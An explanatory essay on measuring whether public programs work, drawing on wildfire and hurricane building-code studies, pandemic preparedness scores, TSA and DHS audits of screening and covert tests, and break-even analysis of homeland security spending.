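In 1991 a firestorm in the hills of Oakland, California, killed 25 people. The state responded with rules for fire-resistant roofs in the mid-1990s, and in 2008 it extended them to walls, windows, vents and decks. *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, working paper 2021, final version 2026) measured whether houses built under these rules survive fires more often.

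Baylis and Boomhower collected records on 55,408 single-family homes inside the boundaries of 112 wildfires in California and four other western states between 2003 and 2020. Thirty-nine percent of the homes burned down. They compared houses of different ages on the same street in the same fire, because a fire burns some districts far more fiercely than others, and old and new houses may stand in different districts.

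A house built in 2008 or later had roughly a 24 percent chance of burning down, compared with 40 percent for a house built in 1990, a difference of about 16 percentage points. The risk didn't change with year of construction for houses built before the mid-1990s, and it began to drop with those built just after the first rules.

New houses might survive better for reasons other than the codes, such as newer wiring or less dried-out wood. To check, the researchers looked at places without wildfire codes, including parts of Arizona, Colorado, Oregon and Washington. Newer houses there survived only slightly better than old ones, a difference chance could explain. After subtracting this improvement, the researchers estimated that the codes reduced the risk of destruction by about 13 percentage points where the state set the rules directly.

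In other areas, local governments could accept or reject the state's map of high-hazard zones, and most accepted. Baylis and Boomhower included every area for which the state had recommended the rules, whether or not the town agreed. Comparing towns that accepted with towns that refused would have mixed the effect of the code with whatever made a town willing to adopt it. The estimated reduction was still 12 points.

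These figures measure what the rules added to voluntary precautions, which is what a legislator deciding on a code needs to know. From inspection data, the researchers estimated that about a third of owners would take the same precautions without a code. If so, the rules changed only the other two-thirds of houses, and the precautions reduce a house's risk by about 19.5 points (13.1 ÷ 0.67), which is the figure a homeowner choosing a roof needs.

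A burning house can ignite the one next door. One older house within 10 meters raised a house's risk by about 2 percentage points, and two or more raised it by about 3, while close neighbors built under the code added almost nothing. Houses more than 40 meters away had no measurable effect, though they should have if some hidden feature of older neighborhoods explained the result. This spillover hides part of the code's benefit, as shared software patches did before Y2K, but the researchers found that the distortion was small here.

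Their study included only houses that had been in a fire, so they needed a separate model of how often fires occur to judge whether the code is worth its cost. If the code adds $15,660 to the cost of building a house and protects it for 40 years, then at a 5 percent discount rate it pays for itself where the yearly chance of a serious wildfire exceeds about 0.45 percent for an isolated house, or 0.27 percent for a house with four close neighbors. Fully refitting an existing house costs about $62,760 and makes sense in only a few extremely dangerous areas.

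### Florida's hurricane code

Florida adopted a strict statewide building code in 2001, after Hurricane Andrew exposed decades of poor construction. Economist Kevin Simmons recounts on PreventionWeb that seven hurricanes made landfall soon after the code took effect. *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) uses ten years of insurance payments to estimate that the code reduced wind losses by up to 72 percent. It estimates that the code saved $6 for each dollar of extra building cost and paid for itself in about eight years.

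In BRINK News' *Building for Disaster*, the researchers report ratios from 2.67 to 7.93, depending on the sample of losses. The code's benefits exceed its costs in every case, but the threefold range is a good reason not to quote the 6 alone. Baylis and Boomhower add that the study relied on totals for whole zip codes and compared houses from different decades. Part of the difference in losses may therefore come from the age of the houses, or from where builders were working in each decade.

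A newer study deals with the age problem by using *regression discontinuity*, which here means comparing houses completed just before and just after the code took effect. A house from 2001 and one from 2003 had aged almost equally by 2017, so a sudden drop in damage between them probably comes from the code. Kobe University's *Image analysis of blue-tarped rooftops underscores the effectiveness of stronger building codes* (2026) describes how David Wolf, Kenji Takeuchi and their colleagues applied this method to more than a million homes in southern Florida after Hurricane Irma. They searched drone and satellite images for blue tarps covering broken roofs, used tarp size as a measure of damage, and checked the results against building permits.

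Houses built under the new code were about 22 percent less likely to have wind damage, and any damage was about 27 percent less severe. Together these figures imply a reduction in total damage of about 43 percent (1 − 0.78 × 0.73), well below 72 percent. The two studies measured different things, since tarps reveal only roof damage and insurers also pay for broken windows and soaked furniture. The tarp study may also understate the code's effect, because owners of old houses must follow the code when they replace the roof, and some had surely done so by 2017.

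After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the evidence for hurricane codes unclear and cited work by the economist Carolyn Dehring. One of her studies, of Hurricane Charley in 2004, conflicts with Simmons's findings, according to Baylis and Boomhower, but it covered only several hundred homes. The Irma study covered over a million, which makes it much stronger evidence, at least for Florida's code in that storm.

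### Who gets protection, and who moves in

Building codes are easier to evaluate than grants because a code covers every new house from a fixed date. Officials choose where grants go, and if they favor the places that flood most, a simple comparison will understate the benefit. Studies that compare places by how much they received have to correct for this. One example is Healy and Malhotra's study, which estimated that $1 of preparedness spending was worth about $15.

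Officials also choose projects that look profitable. FEMA requires evidence that a project is cost-effective before funding it, although applicants can use benefit figures that FEMA has already calculated, as the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *Pre-Calculated Benefits for Project Cost Analysis of Repetitive Loss Properties* explains. The average return on such projects is a poor guide to the return on the next one. Suppose five projects cost $1 million each and save $14 million, $8 million, $5 million, $2 million and $1 million. The average ratio is 6 to 1, but the last project only breaks even, and a sixth would probably lose money.

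A more awkward objection is that protection can draw people into danger. Writing about wildfires, the Hoover Institution argues that when the state pays to protect property from foreseeable hazards, taxpayers subsidize people's decisions to live in risky places. A levee example shows how this can mislead an evaluator.

1. A thousand houses stand by a river, with a 1 in 50 chance each year of a flood that would cost $100,000 per house. Expected damage is $2 million a year.
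2. A levee reduces the chance to 1 in 200, and expected damage falls to $500,000 a year.
3. Builders see that the land is now safer and add 4,000 houses. Expected damage rises to $2.5 million a year, more than before the levee.
4. An evaluator applies the losses-avoided method to all 5,000 houses and credits the levee with saving $7.5 million a year.

Step 4 uses the wrong counterfactual. Without the levee, most of the new houses would not have been there to flood. The levee may still have been worth building, because people value living near the river and each house is safer than the original thousand were. But the $7.5 million is not a reduction in flood damage, and total damage has gone up.

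Some rules reduce losses partly by steering construction away from risky land. Ostriker and Russo studied Florida's floodplain regulations by comparing land just inside and just outside the regulated zones, and houses built before and after the rules took effect. Inside the zones, owners must buy flood insurance and builders must raise new houses. Developers built less there, and the researchers estimate that the rules reduced expected flood damage by 60 percent. About a quarter of that reduction came from people building elsewhere, which an evaluation of only the raised houses would have missed.

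### A preparedness score and a pandemic

Some organizations publish scores of how well prepared countries are for disasters. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, rated 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. The United States ranked first. Within months COVID-19 began to spread, and it reached nearly every country, so researchers could compare the scores with COVID-19 deaths in each country.

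At first the index seemed misleading, because countries with better scores tended to have more deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared scores with deaths per million up to July 2020 and found a correlation of 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The correlation for the Joint External Evaluation, another widely used assessment, was 0.37.

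Timing explains part of this. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major European Union countries and Britain. The correlation between preparedness and deaths was 0.52 early in the pandemic, but it had disappeared by the end of 2020. By July 2021 it was −0.55, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, also point out that highly rated countries have older populations and had earlier epidemics, and that many countries misclassified COVID-19 deaths.

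Differences in age and reporting can easily reverse a comparison between countries. In an invented example, a disease kills 1,000 of every 100,000 people over 65 and 50 of every 100,000 younger people. One country prepares and prevents a third of its deaths. The other does nothing and records only a quarter of its deaths.

| Per 100,000 people | Prepared country | Unprepared country |
|---|---|---|
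| Share of people over 65 | 20% | 3% |
| Deaths expected without preparation | 240 | 79 |
| Actual deaths | 160 | 79 |
| Reported deaths | 160 | 20 |
| Actual deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The prepared country reports eight times as many deaths, although its preparations worked.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both problems in 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal number, to allow for poor reporting. They then adjusted for age by dividing each country's excess deaths by the number expected if its people had died of COVID-19 at the same rate as Americans of the same age. The correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it. When they also allowed for income, a score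 20 points higher was associated with a ratio of excess to expected deaths about 0.84 lower, compared with a world average ratio of 1.79.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows the same reversal in stages. In the first 300 days, countries with a 10 percent higher preparedness score reported about 3 percent more deaths. After correction for missing data, they had 7 percent fewer deaths, and after further correction for age, 10 percent fewer. Only the last result came close to statistical significance.

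These corrections counter the claim that preparedness made things worse, but they are weaker evidence that it saved lives. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's estimates of excess deaths with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the relation between the overall index and deaths disappeared. All three sources have to model deaths in countries with poor records. If a model assumes that more people die where health systems are weak, some of the correlation with preparedness is built in. According to the GHS Index website, some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps publish the index.

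Only the "risk environment" category still predicted fewer deaths with all three sets of estimates. It covers general conditions such as effective government, inequality and infrastructure, rather than specific preparations for a pandemic. A country's score for emergency response operations had almost no correlation with its deaths, even in the estimates most favorable to the index.

The United States had only the 41st-lowest death ratio among 57 high-income countries. The Burnet Institute (2025) calculates that Australia would have had 55,000 more deaths between 2020 and 2023 at the death rate of either the United States or Britain, both of which the index had ranked above it. Australia could close its borders more easily because it is an island. But Ledesma and colleagues also blame the poor American result on differing state policies, rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the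 public. The United States had scored well on the index for its laboratories and plans, but nobody could measure in 2019 how officials would use them.

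## Choosing performance measures: outputs, covert tests and outcomes

A hurricane or a pandemic eventually tests an agency's preparations, but most years have neither. Agencies have to report on their programs every year, so they need measures that are informative even without such a test.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes a yearly performance report, with targets and results, and a financial report that also describes its achievements. The table classifies six figures for fiscal 2025. The number of arrests comes from FedScoop's article on the latest performance report, *ICE credits technology, data-sharing for exceeding arrest goals*, and the other five figures come from DHS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026). An *intermediate measure* tracks a result between a program's activity and the harm it should reduce.

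| Figure | Type | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Over 700 border staff sent to the presidential inauguration | Output | Whether anyone would have attacked |
| 167,651 arrests of immigrants with criminal convictions or pending charges | Output | How many crimes the arrests prevented |
| One 2,900-foot drug tunnel dismantled | Intermediate | How soon smugglers found another route |
| 510,000 pounds of cocaine seized at sea | Intermediate | How much got through |
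| "183 million lethal doses" of cocaine seized | The same seizures, restated as harm | How many people would have died |
| Illegal border crossings 93 percent lower in May 2025 than in May 2024 | Outcome | How many there would have been under the old policies |

The number of lethal doses is the weight of the seized cocaine divided by about 1.3 grams, so it measures output rather than outcome. That many doses would be enough to kill more than half the US population, but the Coast Guard did not prevent that many deaths. To estimate how many deaths it prevented, an evaluator would need to know how much the seizures reduced cocaine use.

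Even the weight seized is hard to interpret. Suppose smugglers ship 1,000 tons one year and patrols catch 10 percent. The next year they ship 2,000 tons and patrols catch 8 percent. Seizures rise from 100 tons to 160, but the amount that gets through more than doubles, from 900 tons to 1,840.

The number of border crossings is the measure closest to what border control is meant to change. But comparing crossings in May with those in the previous May assumes that the number would otherwise have stayed the same, and nobody can directly count the people agents never noticed.

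### What the law requires

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, which Congress updated in 2010, requires agencies to set goals and measure their progress. An agency can do much of this by counting its activities, such as patrols. Managers control how many patrols they send out, know the number the next day, and can set a target for next year. The number of attacks is a poor yearly measure when attacks are rare, because even a useless program would usually meet a target of zero.

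Congress wrote 43 border security metrics into law. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported 40 of them for 2023, but 19 of those differed in scope or calculation from the legal definitions, according to *GAO*, HSToday's summary of findings by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. For one metric, DHS gave only Coast Guard data, although the law also required data from its other agencies.

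### What GAO found at airports

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) examines what TSA knew about six of its programs in fiscal 2015. The auditors analyzed TSA's performance and test data, looked for errors, and interviewed the officials who ran the programs.

| Program | Direct cost | What TSA measured | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching passengers to watch lists | $99 million | Records checked, matches found | No count of missed matches |
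| Checkpoint screening | $2,294 million | Covert tests, staff proficiency tests | Local covert tests gave results that were too good |
| Checked baggage screening | $1,332 million | Covert tests, staff proficiency tests | Local covert tests may have had the same flaw |
| Bomb-sniffing dogs | $119 million | Certification tests, covert tests | Covert test data had duplicates, errors and possible gaps |
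| Behavior detection | $189 million | Nothing on effectiveness | Little valid evidence for the method |
| Air marshals | $801 million | Flights covered | Nothing on effectiveness |

The last two programs cost $990 million, about a fifth of the total.

A watch-list matching program can check every passenger record and still miss half of the listed passengers. TSA officials nevertheless cited the number of records checked (all 816 million) and the number of matches found (15,383) as proof that their program worked. Planting fake records is a better test. If the system flags 970 of 1,000 planted names, it misses about 3 percent of names like those. In 2016, after GAO asked for a measure of missed matches, TSA hired a contractor to assess how well the system avoided them.

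Air marshals are armed officers who travel on selected flights. TSA scored the air marshal service on whether it covered the flights it had planned to cover. Officials said its main contribution was deterrence, and cited as evidence that nobody had hijacked an American carrier since 2002. However, no hijackings originated in the United States between 1991 and 1999 either, before the service expanded greatly after September 11. Airlines also strengthened their cockpit doors after the attacks.

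TSA had somewhat better evidence for another, unnamed security measure. A 2014 article in an al-Qaeda online magazine encouraged attackers to avoid airports that used the measure. The writer evidently took it seriously, but attackers who followed the advice might have gone to other airports.

GAO mentions several ways to study deterrence. One, suggested by researchers at a DHS-funded center, is to let undercover testers choose their own method of attack and see which defenses they avoid. Real attackers might choose differently because, unlike testers, they risk death or prison, but the exercise would at least show where a well-informed person sees the weakest point.

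From 2018 to 2021, TSA studied how attackers might respond if it made checkpoint screening, baggage tests or air marshals more visible or less predictable. Another part of DHS studied whether anyone could measure the deterrent effect of dogs. GAO had recommended only exploring methods of measuring deterrence, and it then closed that recommendation as implemented. This doesn't mean that TSA can now say how many attacks air marshals deter. GAO also closed a recommendation to compare costs and effectiveness across programs, after TSA added both to its planning process.

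### Sixty years of research on lying

Under TSA's behavior detection program, officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception and sent some for extra screening. By 2013 the program had cost about $900 million.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) tests the program's premise against four meta-analyses, which pool the results of more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. In those studies, people who tried to spot deception from behavior did no better than chance, or only slightly better. GAO also found that referral rates varied a lot between airports, and 21 of the 25 officers it interviewed said that some of the behavioral signs were subjective.

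In DHS's own 2011 study, officers using the behavioral signs found more high-risk passengers than random selection did. GAO identified two serious flaws. The researchers started with 24 airports and added another 18 more than seven months later, so differences between seasons or airports could have affected the comparison. The officers also knew which passengers had been chosen at random, and may have examined the others more carefully. Because the study counted results such as a fake identity document, even a sound version would not have shown that officers could spot a bomber.

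DHS disputed GAO's analysis and rejected its recommendation to limit funding. It could reasonably have argued that a person about to attack an aircraft may behave differently from a volunteer lying in an experiment, but it would then have needed evidence about such people. TSA cut its list of signs from 94 to 36 and, in 2017, sent GAO 178 sources to support the new list. GAO concluded that 175 of them gave no valid evidence for any particular sign, and that the other three supported eight of the 36. TSA ended the standalone program that year and moved about 2,660 positions into ordinary screening.

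GAO reached a useful conclusion without counting attacks. When a program depends on a claim about human ability, researchers can test that claim directly, no matter how rare attacks are.

### Nineteen tasks out of 44

In 2011 the government adopted a plan with 44 domestic tasks for preventing violent extremism. GAO's *Countering Violent Extremism* (2017) reports that by December 2016 agencies had completed 19, were working on 23, and had not begun two. The completed tasks included outreach meetings and new material for police training.

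GAO could not determine whether the agencies' work had left the country better off than in 2011. The agencies had never agreed on measurable outcomes, so GAO could not have determined this even if they had completed all 44 tasks.

DHS and the Justice Department accepted GAO's recommendations to set measurable outcomes and assess progress, but the task force responsible for the work later disbanded. GAO closed the recommendations as not implemented. The White House issued a new strategy against domestic terrorism in June 2021, and GAO planned to assess it.

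Grants for disaster preparedness raise a similar problem. A count of radios bought or exercises held doesn't show how quickly emergency crews could evacuate a hospital. Unannounced, timed drills before and after the grant would measure this better. The need for better measures has become more urgent because the White House proposed cuts to FEMA grants in its 2027 budget, and the savings don't show how much protection would be lost. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) lists disaster preparedness and response as one of three areas at DHS that need timely attention.

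### What 67 failures in 70 tests can show

Covert tests, in which undercover testers try to get fake weapons or bombs past screeners, are usually the best intermediate measure for a program meant to prevent rare attacks, because evaluators can stage as many attempts as they need.

In 2015, news reports said that undercover testers from the DHS inspector general's office had got prohibited items past screeners at US airports in 67 of 70 attempts. The detection rate was 4.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 12 percent. Chance can't explain such a low rate, but 70 tests are too few to track modest progress. If screeners had caught seven items instead of three in a second round of 70 tests, the detection rate would have more than doubled, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

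The interval accounts only for chance variation. The tests estimate how often screeners detect particular items, hidden in particular ways by testers who may know the procedures well. Screeners might be much more likely to catch a less skilled attacker. If the testers concentrated on known weak points, the result is useful for assessing those points but is a poor guide to the average checkpoint.

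TSA officials told GAO that they ran about 4,000 tests a year with teams from headquarters and 8,000 with local staff. With a random sample of 4,000 tests, the margin of error for the national detection rate is less than 2 percentage points. But 4,000 tests spread over about 440 airports is only about nine per airport. An airport that detects half of all test items would usually find between two and seven of the nine, so a ranking of airports based on one year would mostly reflect luck.

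TSA also projects images of guns and bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether screeners notice them. This produces far more data at little cost, but it tests only whether someone recognizes an image. It can't show whether a body scanner would find something under a passenger's clothes.

Covert test results are useful only if they reach someone who can fix the problem. CBS News reported in March 2026 that after the inspector general's latest round of tests, DHS restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. Agencies have 90 days to say whether they agree with an audit and what they will do about it. Nearly five months after the audit report, TSA had not done so, although former DHS secretary Kristi Noem had testified that all the recommendations were already in place.

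### From detection to lives saved

Suppose that better scanners raise the detection rate in covert tests from 5 to 50 percent (both figures are invented). To estimate how many lives this saves, an evaluator has to make several further assumptions.

| Link | Value | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of real bombs | Rises from 5% to 50% | Attackers hide bombs about as well as testers do |
| Attempts at checkpoints | One every five years | The base rate is known |
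| Undetected bombers who succeed | 50% | Crew, passengers and faulty bombs stop the rest, whatever the scanners do |
| Deaths per success | 150 | The bomb destroys one airliner |
| Bombers who avoid checkpoints because of the scanners | 50% | They hear about the improvement and believe it |
| What those bombers do instead | Half give up, half attack elsewhere | An attack elsewhere kills 40 people on average |

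1. With the old scanners, expected deaths are 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 150, or about 14 a year.
2. If attackers don't change their behavior, the new scanners reduce this to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 150, or 7.5.
3. If half of the bombers avoid checkpoints, deaths on aircraft fall to about 3.8 a year. Attacks elsewhere add 0.05 × 40, or 2, for a total of about 5.8.
4. The scanners therefore save about 8.5 lives a year.

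Detection becomes ten times as likely, but deaths on aircraft fall only by about half in step 2, because they depend on the share of bombs that screeners miss, which drops from 95 to 50 percent. For the same reason, doubling detection from 5 to 10 percent would prevent only about one in 19 of the deaths.

The scanners' benefit depends on the base rate of attempted bombings as much as on anything the tests measure. If someone would attempt a bombing only once in 50 years, the scanners save 0.85 lives a year, a tenth as many, even though the test results are the same. Displacement could reverse the benefit. If everyone who avoided the checkpoints attacked elsewhere and killed 150 people on average, total deaths would rise to almost 19 a year.

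The third link is also uncertain. Bombers who get past better scanners may be more skilled than those who got past the old ones, so more than half of them might succeed. Evaluators would need to study the layers of security together. TSA's model for comparing combinations of programs covered checkpoints and checked baggage but left out air marshals and cockpit doors. It used expert opinion where it had no effectiveness data, as for behavior detection.

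Deterrence depends on what attackers believe about the checkpoint. If screeners had caught real bombers at the same rate as the testers in 2015, about 22 would have got through for each one caught. So if the tests were typical, interception can't be the main reason for the lack of bombings. Either screening deterred people who thought it was much better than it was, or hardly anyone was attempting an attack.

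### When a measure becomes a target

People judged by a number find ways to improve it, sometimes without improving what it was meant to track. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement made more than twice as many arrests of people with criminal convictions or pending charges as its 2025 goal, and DHS then raised the yearly target to 400,000, FedScoop reports. If a minor conviction counts as much as a violent one, officers can meet the target fastest by arresting whoever is easiest to find. Arrests could more than double while the number of dangerous people arrested stayed the same or fell. An evaluator could check for this by comparing the mix of minor and serious offenses among those arrested before and after the target went up.

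Covert tests can also give inaccurate results. TSA once relied on tests that local staff arranged at their own airports. In fiscal 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than they had on the local tests. Screeners may have recognized the local testers, or those testers may have hidden the items less carefully. The comparison doesn't show which, but the reported pass rates were probably too high. In 2016, TSA began sending teams from headquarters to check the local results.

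A gap between two measures of the same thing is the clearest sign of trouble. If local tests show detection rising from 60 to 90 percent over three years while outside testers keep getting 50 percent, staff have probably learned how to pass the local tests. Screeners passed nearly 95 percent of the components of their 2015 proficiency reviews on the first try, but news reports that year described 67 failures in 70 covert tests. The two results are compatible because the reviews tested whether staff could carry out tasks such as a pat-down or a bag search when they knew someone was assessing them.

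Agencies can make gaming harder by having outsiders run a random sample of the tests and by changing the hidden items without notice. They should also keep a few measures without targets. Keeping every result secret would prevent some gaming, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to notice any gaming that remained.

### What counts are good for

None of this makes output measures useless. They are cheap, they are available within days, and they can reveal that a program never ran.

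*Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, November 2026) describes an audit of about 20 airports where TSA had failed to enforce its own screening rules. Some workers kept active badges for months despite security notices that should have disqualified them. The auditors could identify these failures without knowing how many airport workers are terrorists, because an unfinished background check can't stop someone who already has a badge.

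Auditors had found something similar in TSA's computer systems a few weeks earlier. According to Biometric Update's *DHS audit exposes TSA access control failures amid biometric expansion*, TSA had skipped some yearly reviews of who could use sensitive accounts and had been slow to disable the accounts of people who had left. The public version of the audit doesn't establish that an intruder exploited these lapses, but it does show that TSA couldn't have credited the skipped reviews with keeping intruders out.

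Counts are also needed to interpret other results, because a program's overall effect is roughly its effect where staff carry it out times the share of cases where they do. If a background check identifies 90 percent of dangerous applicants, but staff finish it in time for only 60 percent of badges, the program stops 54 percent of dangerous applicants. An evaluator who saw only that total might conclude that the check is weak and pay for a better one. A check that identified 95 percent would raise the total to 57 percent, while finishing the original check on time for every badge would raise it to 90 percent.

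This calculation leaves out deterrence, which may last for a while without any checks. An applicant with something to hide may stay away because he assumes someone will look at his record, at least until he hears about a colleague who got a badge without a check.

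## Break-even analysis when benefits cannot be observed

An agency can measure how often its screeners catch fake bombs, but whether the screening is worth the money also depends on how many people would attempt a real attack. *Break-even analysis* treats that number as unknown. The evaluator calculates how much harm a program must prevent for its benefits to equal its cost, then asks whether that much harm was likely without the program.

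### The formula

Slate explains the inputs with the example of a dangerous curve on a road. The analyst needs the yearly number of accidents as things stand, the cost of an accident, and the share of the harm that a safety measure would remove. The yearly benefit is their product:

B = N × L × R

Here N is the number of harmful events a year without the program, L is the loss per event, and R is the share of the expected loss that the program removes. A program that costs C a year breaks even when B equals C, so

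N = C ÷ (L × R)

Suppose a crash barrier on a curve costs $20,000 a year, an accident costs $100,000, and the barrier removes 40 percent of the harm. The barrier pays for itself if the curve would average at least one accident every two years without it (20,000 ÷ 40,000 = 0.5 a year). A highway department can check the accident record to see whether the curve meets that threshold.

A counterterrorism agency has no such record, because its data on attacks come from periods when security was already in place. For terrorism, N is the number of *otherwise successful attacks*, meaning those that would succeed without the program. The program prevents only N × R of them, which equals C ÷ L at the break-even point.

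### Four attacks a day

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, applied the formula to the increase in American security spending after September 11, 2001. They assumed the older security measures would continue and asked only whether the additional money was well spent.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $75 billion | Increase by 2009: $50 billion in federal homeland security, $15 billion in intelligence, $10 billion by states and cities |
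| Loss per attack | $100 million | A high figure for a small attack, such as the car bomb that failed in Times Square in 2010 |
| Share of risk removed | 45% | An assumption meant to favor the spending |

The result is $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 attacks a year, more than four a day.

The inputs bias the analysis in the government's favor in two ways. The cost leaves out roughly $200 billion a year of other items, mostly the wars that followed the attacks. Mueller and Stewart also add the 45 percent reduction in risk to another 50 percent that they credit to older measures and a more watchful public, for a total of 95 percent. They quote Michael Sheehan, a former New York counterterrorism official, who thought the new money had contributed little. They also point out that passengers and crew stopped the shoe bomber and the 2009 underwear bomber, and that a street peddler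 reported the Times Square bomb.

The figure of 1,667 needs correcting, though the correction doesn't justify the spending. Mueller and Stewart define N as the attacks that would succeed without the *new* measures, but the 45 percent is a share of the risk before older measures and public vigilance remove half of it. The new spending removes 90 percent of the remaining half (45 ÷ 50), which lowers the threshold to 833 attacks a year. On either reading, the new spending has to prevent 750 attacks a year ($75 billion divided by $100 million), or about two a day, to break even.

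### How much depends on the attack assumed

The same calculation gives very different answers for larger attacks.

| Loss per attack | Example | Otherwise successful attacks needed | Attacks the new spending must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Times Square, 2010 | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| $1 billion | | 167 a year | 75 a year |
| $5 billion | London, 2005 (upper estimate) | 33 a year | 15 a year |
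| $200 billion | September 11 | 5 in 6 years | 3 in 8 years |
| $1 trillion | Nuclear device in a port | 1 in 6 years | 1 in 13 years |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear device at Grand Central Terminal | 1 in 30 years | 1 in 67 years |

(Mueller and Stewart write that attacks like September 11 would have to happen more than once a year, but their inputs give 0.83.)

The threshold falls by a factor of 50,000 from the first row to the last, whereas changing the 45 percent could lower it by little more than a factor of two. The choice of attack therefore almost determines the conclusion.

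Mueller and Stewart defend the upper rows. Outside war zones, successful attacks by groups like al-Qaeda have generally done less than $1 million of property damage and killed few people, so a typical total loss is tens of millions of dollars. They also doubt that a second September 11 would cost as much as the first, because much of the first one's cost came from the shock.

The spending is harder to justify in the lower rows than it looks, because a 45 percent reduction in risk is much less believable there. Nearly half of federal homeland security money goes to protecting infrastructure, and barriers around a building are little use against a nuclear bomb. If the $75 billion reduced the nuclear risk by only 2 percent, terrorists would otherwise have to set off a bomb at Grand Central three times every four years for the spending to pay for itself. Mueller and Stewart advise people who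 fear nuclear terrorism to spend money on preventing that specifically.

The same assumptions also allow a check against recorded losses from attacks. If security removes 95 percent of the risk, and the new spending accounts for 45 of those percentage points, 5 percent of the harm still occurs. The new spending therefore prevents nine dollars of loss for each dollar of loss that attacks still cause (45 ÷ 5). It breaks even if attacks still cost the country about $8.3 billion a year.

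If all attacks were small, that would mean 83 successful $100 million attacks every year, and nothing like this has happened. If all were as large as September 11, it would mean one every 24 years. There have been none in the 25 years since, but at that rate the chance of going that long without one is about 35 percent. The record therefore refutes the idea that the spending pays for itself by stopping small attacks, but not the idea that it does so by stopping a few enormous ones.

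A defender who takes the second position would have to argue that most of the prevented attacks were never exposed because the attackers gave up before they had a plan. At the break-even rate, there would have been about 20 otherwise successful attacks on the scale of September 11 in those 25 years, and the new spending would have prevented about nine. But according to Mueller and Stewart, the plots exposed in the first decade would have killed far fewer than 3,000 people a year even if every one had succeeded.

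### Why regulators use the method

US agencies must compare the benefits and costs of a major rule before they issue it, following Circular A-4 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). According to RAND's report on a 2011 workshop about border security rules, the circular instructs agencies that can't put a price on an important benefit to carry out a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis to find how small that benefit could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost.

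The workshop discussed the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which is in effect again. OMB issued a revised circular in November 2023 and applied it to proposed rules starting in March 2024. OMB rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

Security agencies have good reasons to use break-even analysis. They can estimate a rule's costs fairly well, but its benefits are hard to estimate because terrorist attacks are few and unlike each other, attackers change their methods in response to new rules, and agencies are reluctant to publish what they know about weak points. US Customs and Border Protection was already using break-even analysis for these reasons when it sponsored the workshop, and it hoped to learn of a better method. The participants mostly told it to keep the method and to describe more fully the conditions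 under which a rule's benefits would exceed its costs.

A break-even calculation can satisfy the instructions without any evidence that the rule works. For a proposed rule on the security of large aircraft, TSA calculated break-even points for four kinds of attack. The Mercatus Center, a research group that scores agencies' regulatory analyses, gave the analysis four points out of five for its treatment of uncertainty but none for empirical support, because TSA cited no evidence that its earlier aircraft rules had improved outcomes.

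Skipping the calculation is worse. Mueller and Stewart could find no cost-benefit study of TSA's full-body scanners, which were to cost $1.2 billion a year, although congressional auditors had called such a study important. They also describe a scoring system that DHS often used to decide which targets to protect. It added a score of up to 80 for a target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack to a score of up to 20 for the likelihood of one. A dam that nobody would ever attack could score 80 and 0, which multiply to a risk of zero, but adding the scores would rank it above a station with 50 and 20.

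### Passports at the land border

A more careful use of break-even analysis concerns a rule about travel documents. Americans used to be able to return by land from Canada or Mexico without a passport. A 2004 law required DHS to find a reliable way to check identity and citizenship, and from 2009 nearly everyone entering by land had to show a passport or one of a few other secure documents. While the government was drafting the rule, RAND researchers LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, calculated what the rule would need to achieve to break even.

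They avoided picking a single attack. Instead they used a model that the firm Risk Management Solutions had built for insurers. It covers 37 modes of attack, from a 600-pound bomb to genetically engineered smallpox, and more than 3,000 American targets. Twice a year, experts judge how likely an attack is and which cities, targets and weapons terrorists would choose. Physical models then estimate the damage from each combination. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding up the results gives the expected loss from terrorism in a year, which replaces N × L in the formula. The unknown is now the share of that loss that the rule has to remove:

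R = C ÷ expected annual loss

If the answer is above 1, the rule can't pay for itself, since it costs more than all the harm it could prevent.

The preferred version of the rule would cost $360 million a year, including what travelers would pay for documents and the value of trips they would no longer take. Under the model's standard estimate, terrorist attacks would cause an average of 450 deaths, thousands of injuries and $1.3 billion of property damage a year. The averages cover many simulated years, most with much less harm and a few with catastrophic losses.

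To add deaths and injuries to the property damage, LaTourrette and Willis had to assign them dollar values. They tried several methods, and they also halved and doubled the level of risk. The table shows the share of all U.S. terrorism risk that the rule would have to remove to break even.

| How casualties are priced | Low risk | Standard risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs and lost work only | 35% | 17% | 8.7% |
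| What people pay to avoid harm, $3 million per death | 26% | 13% | 6.6% |
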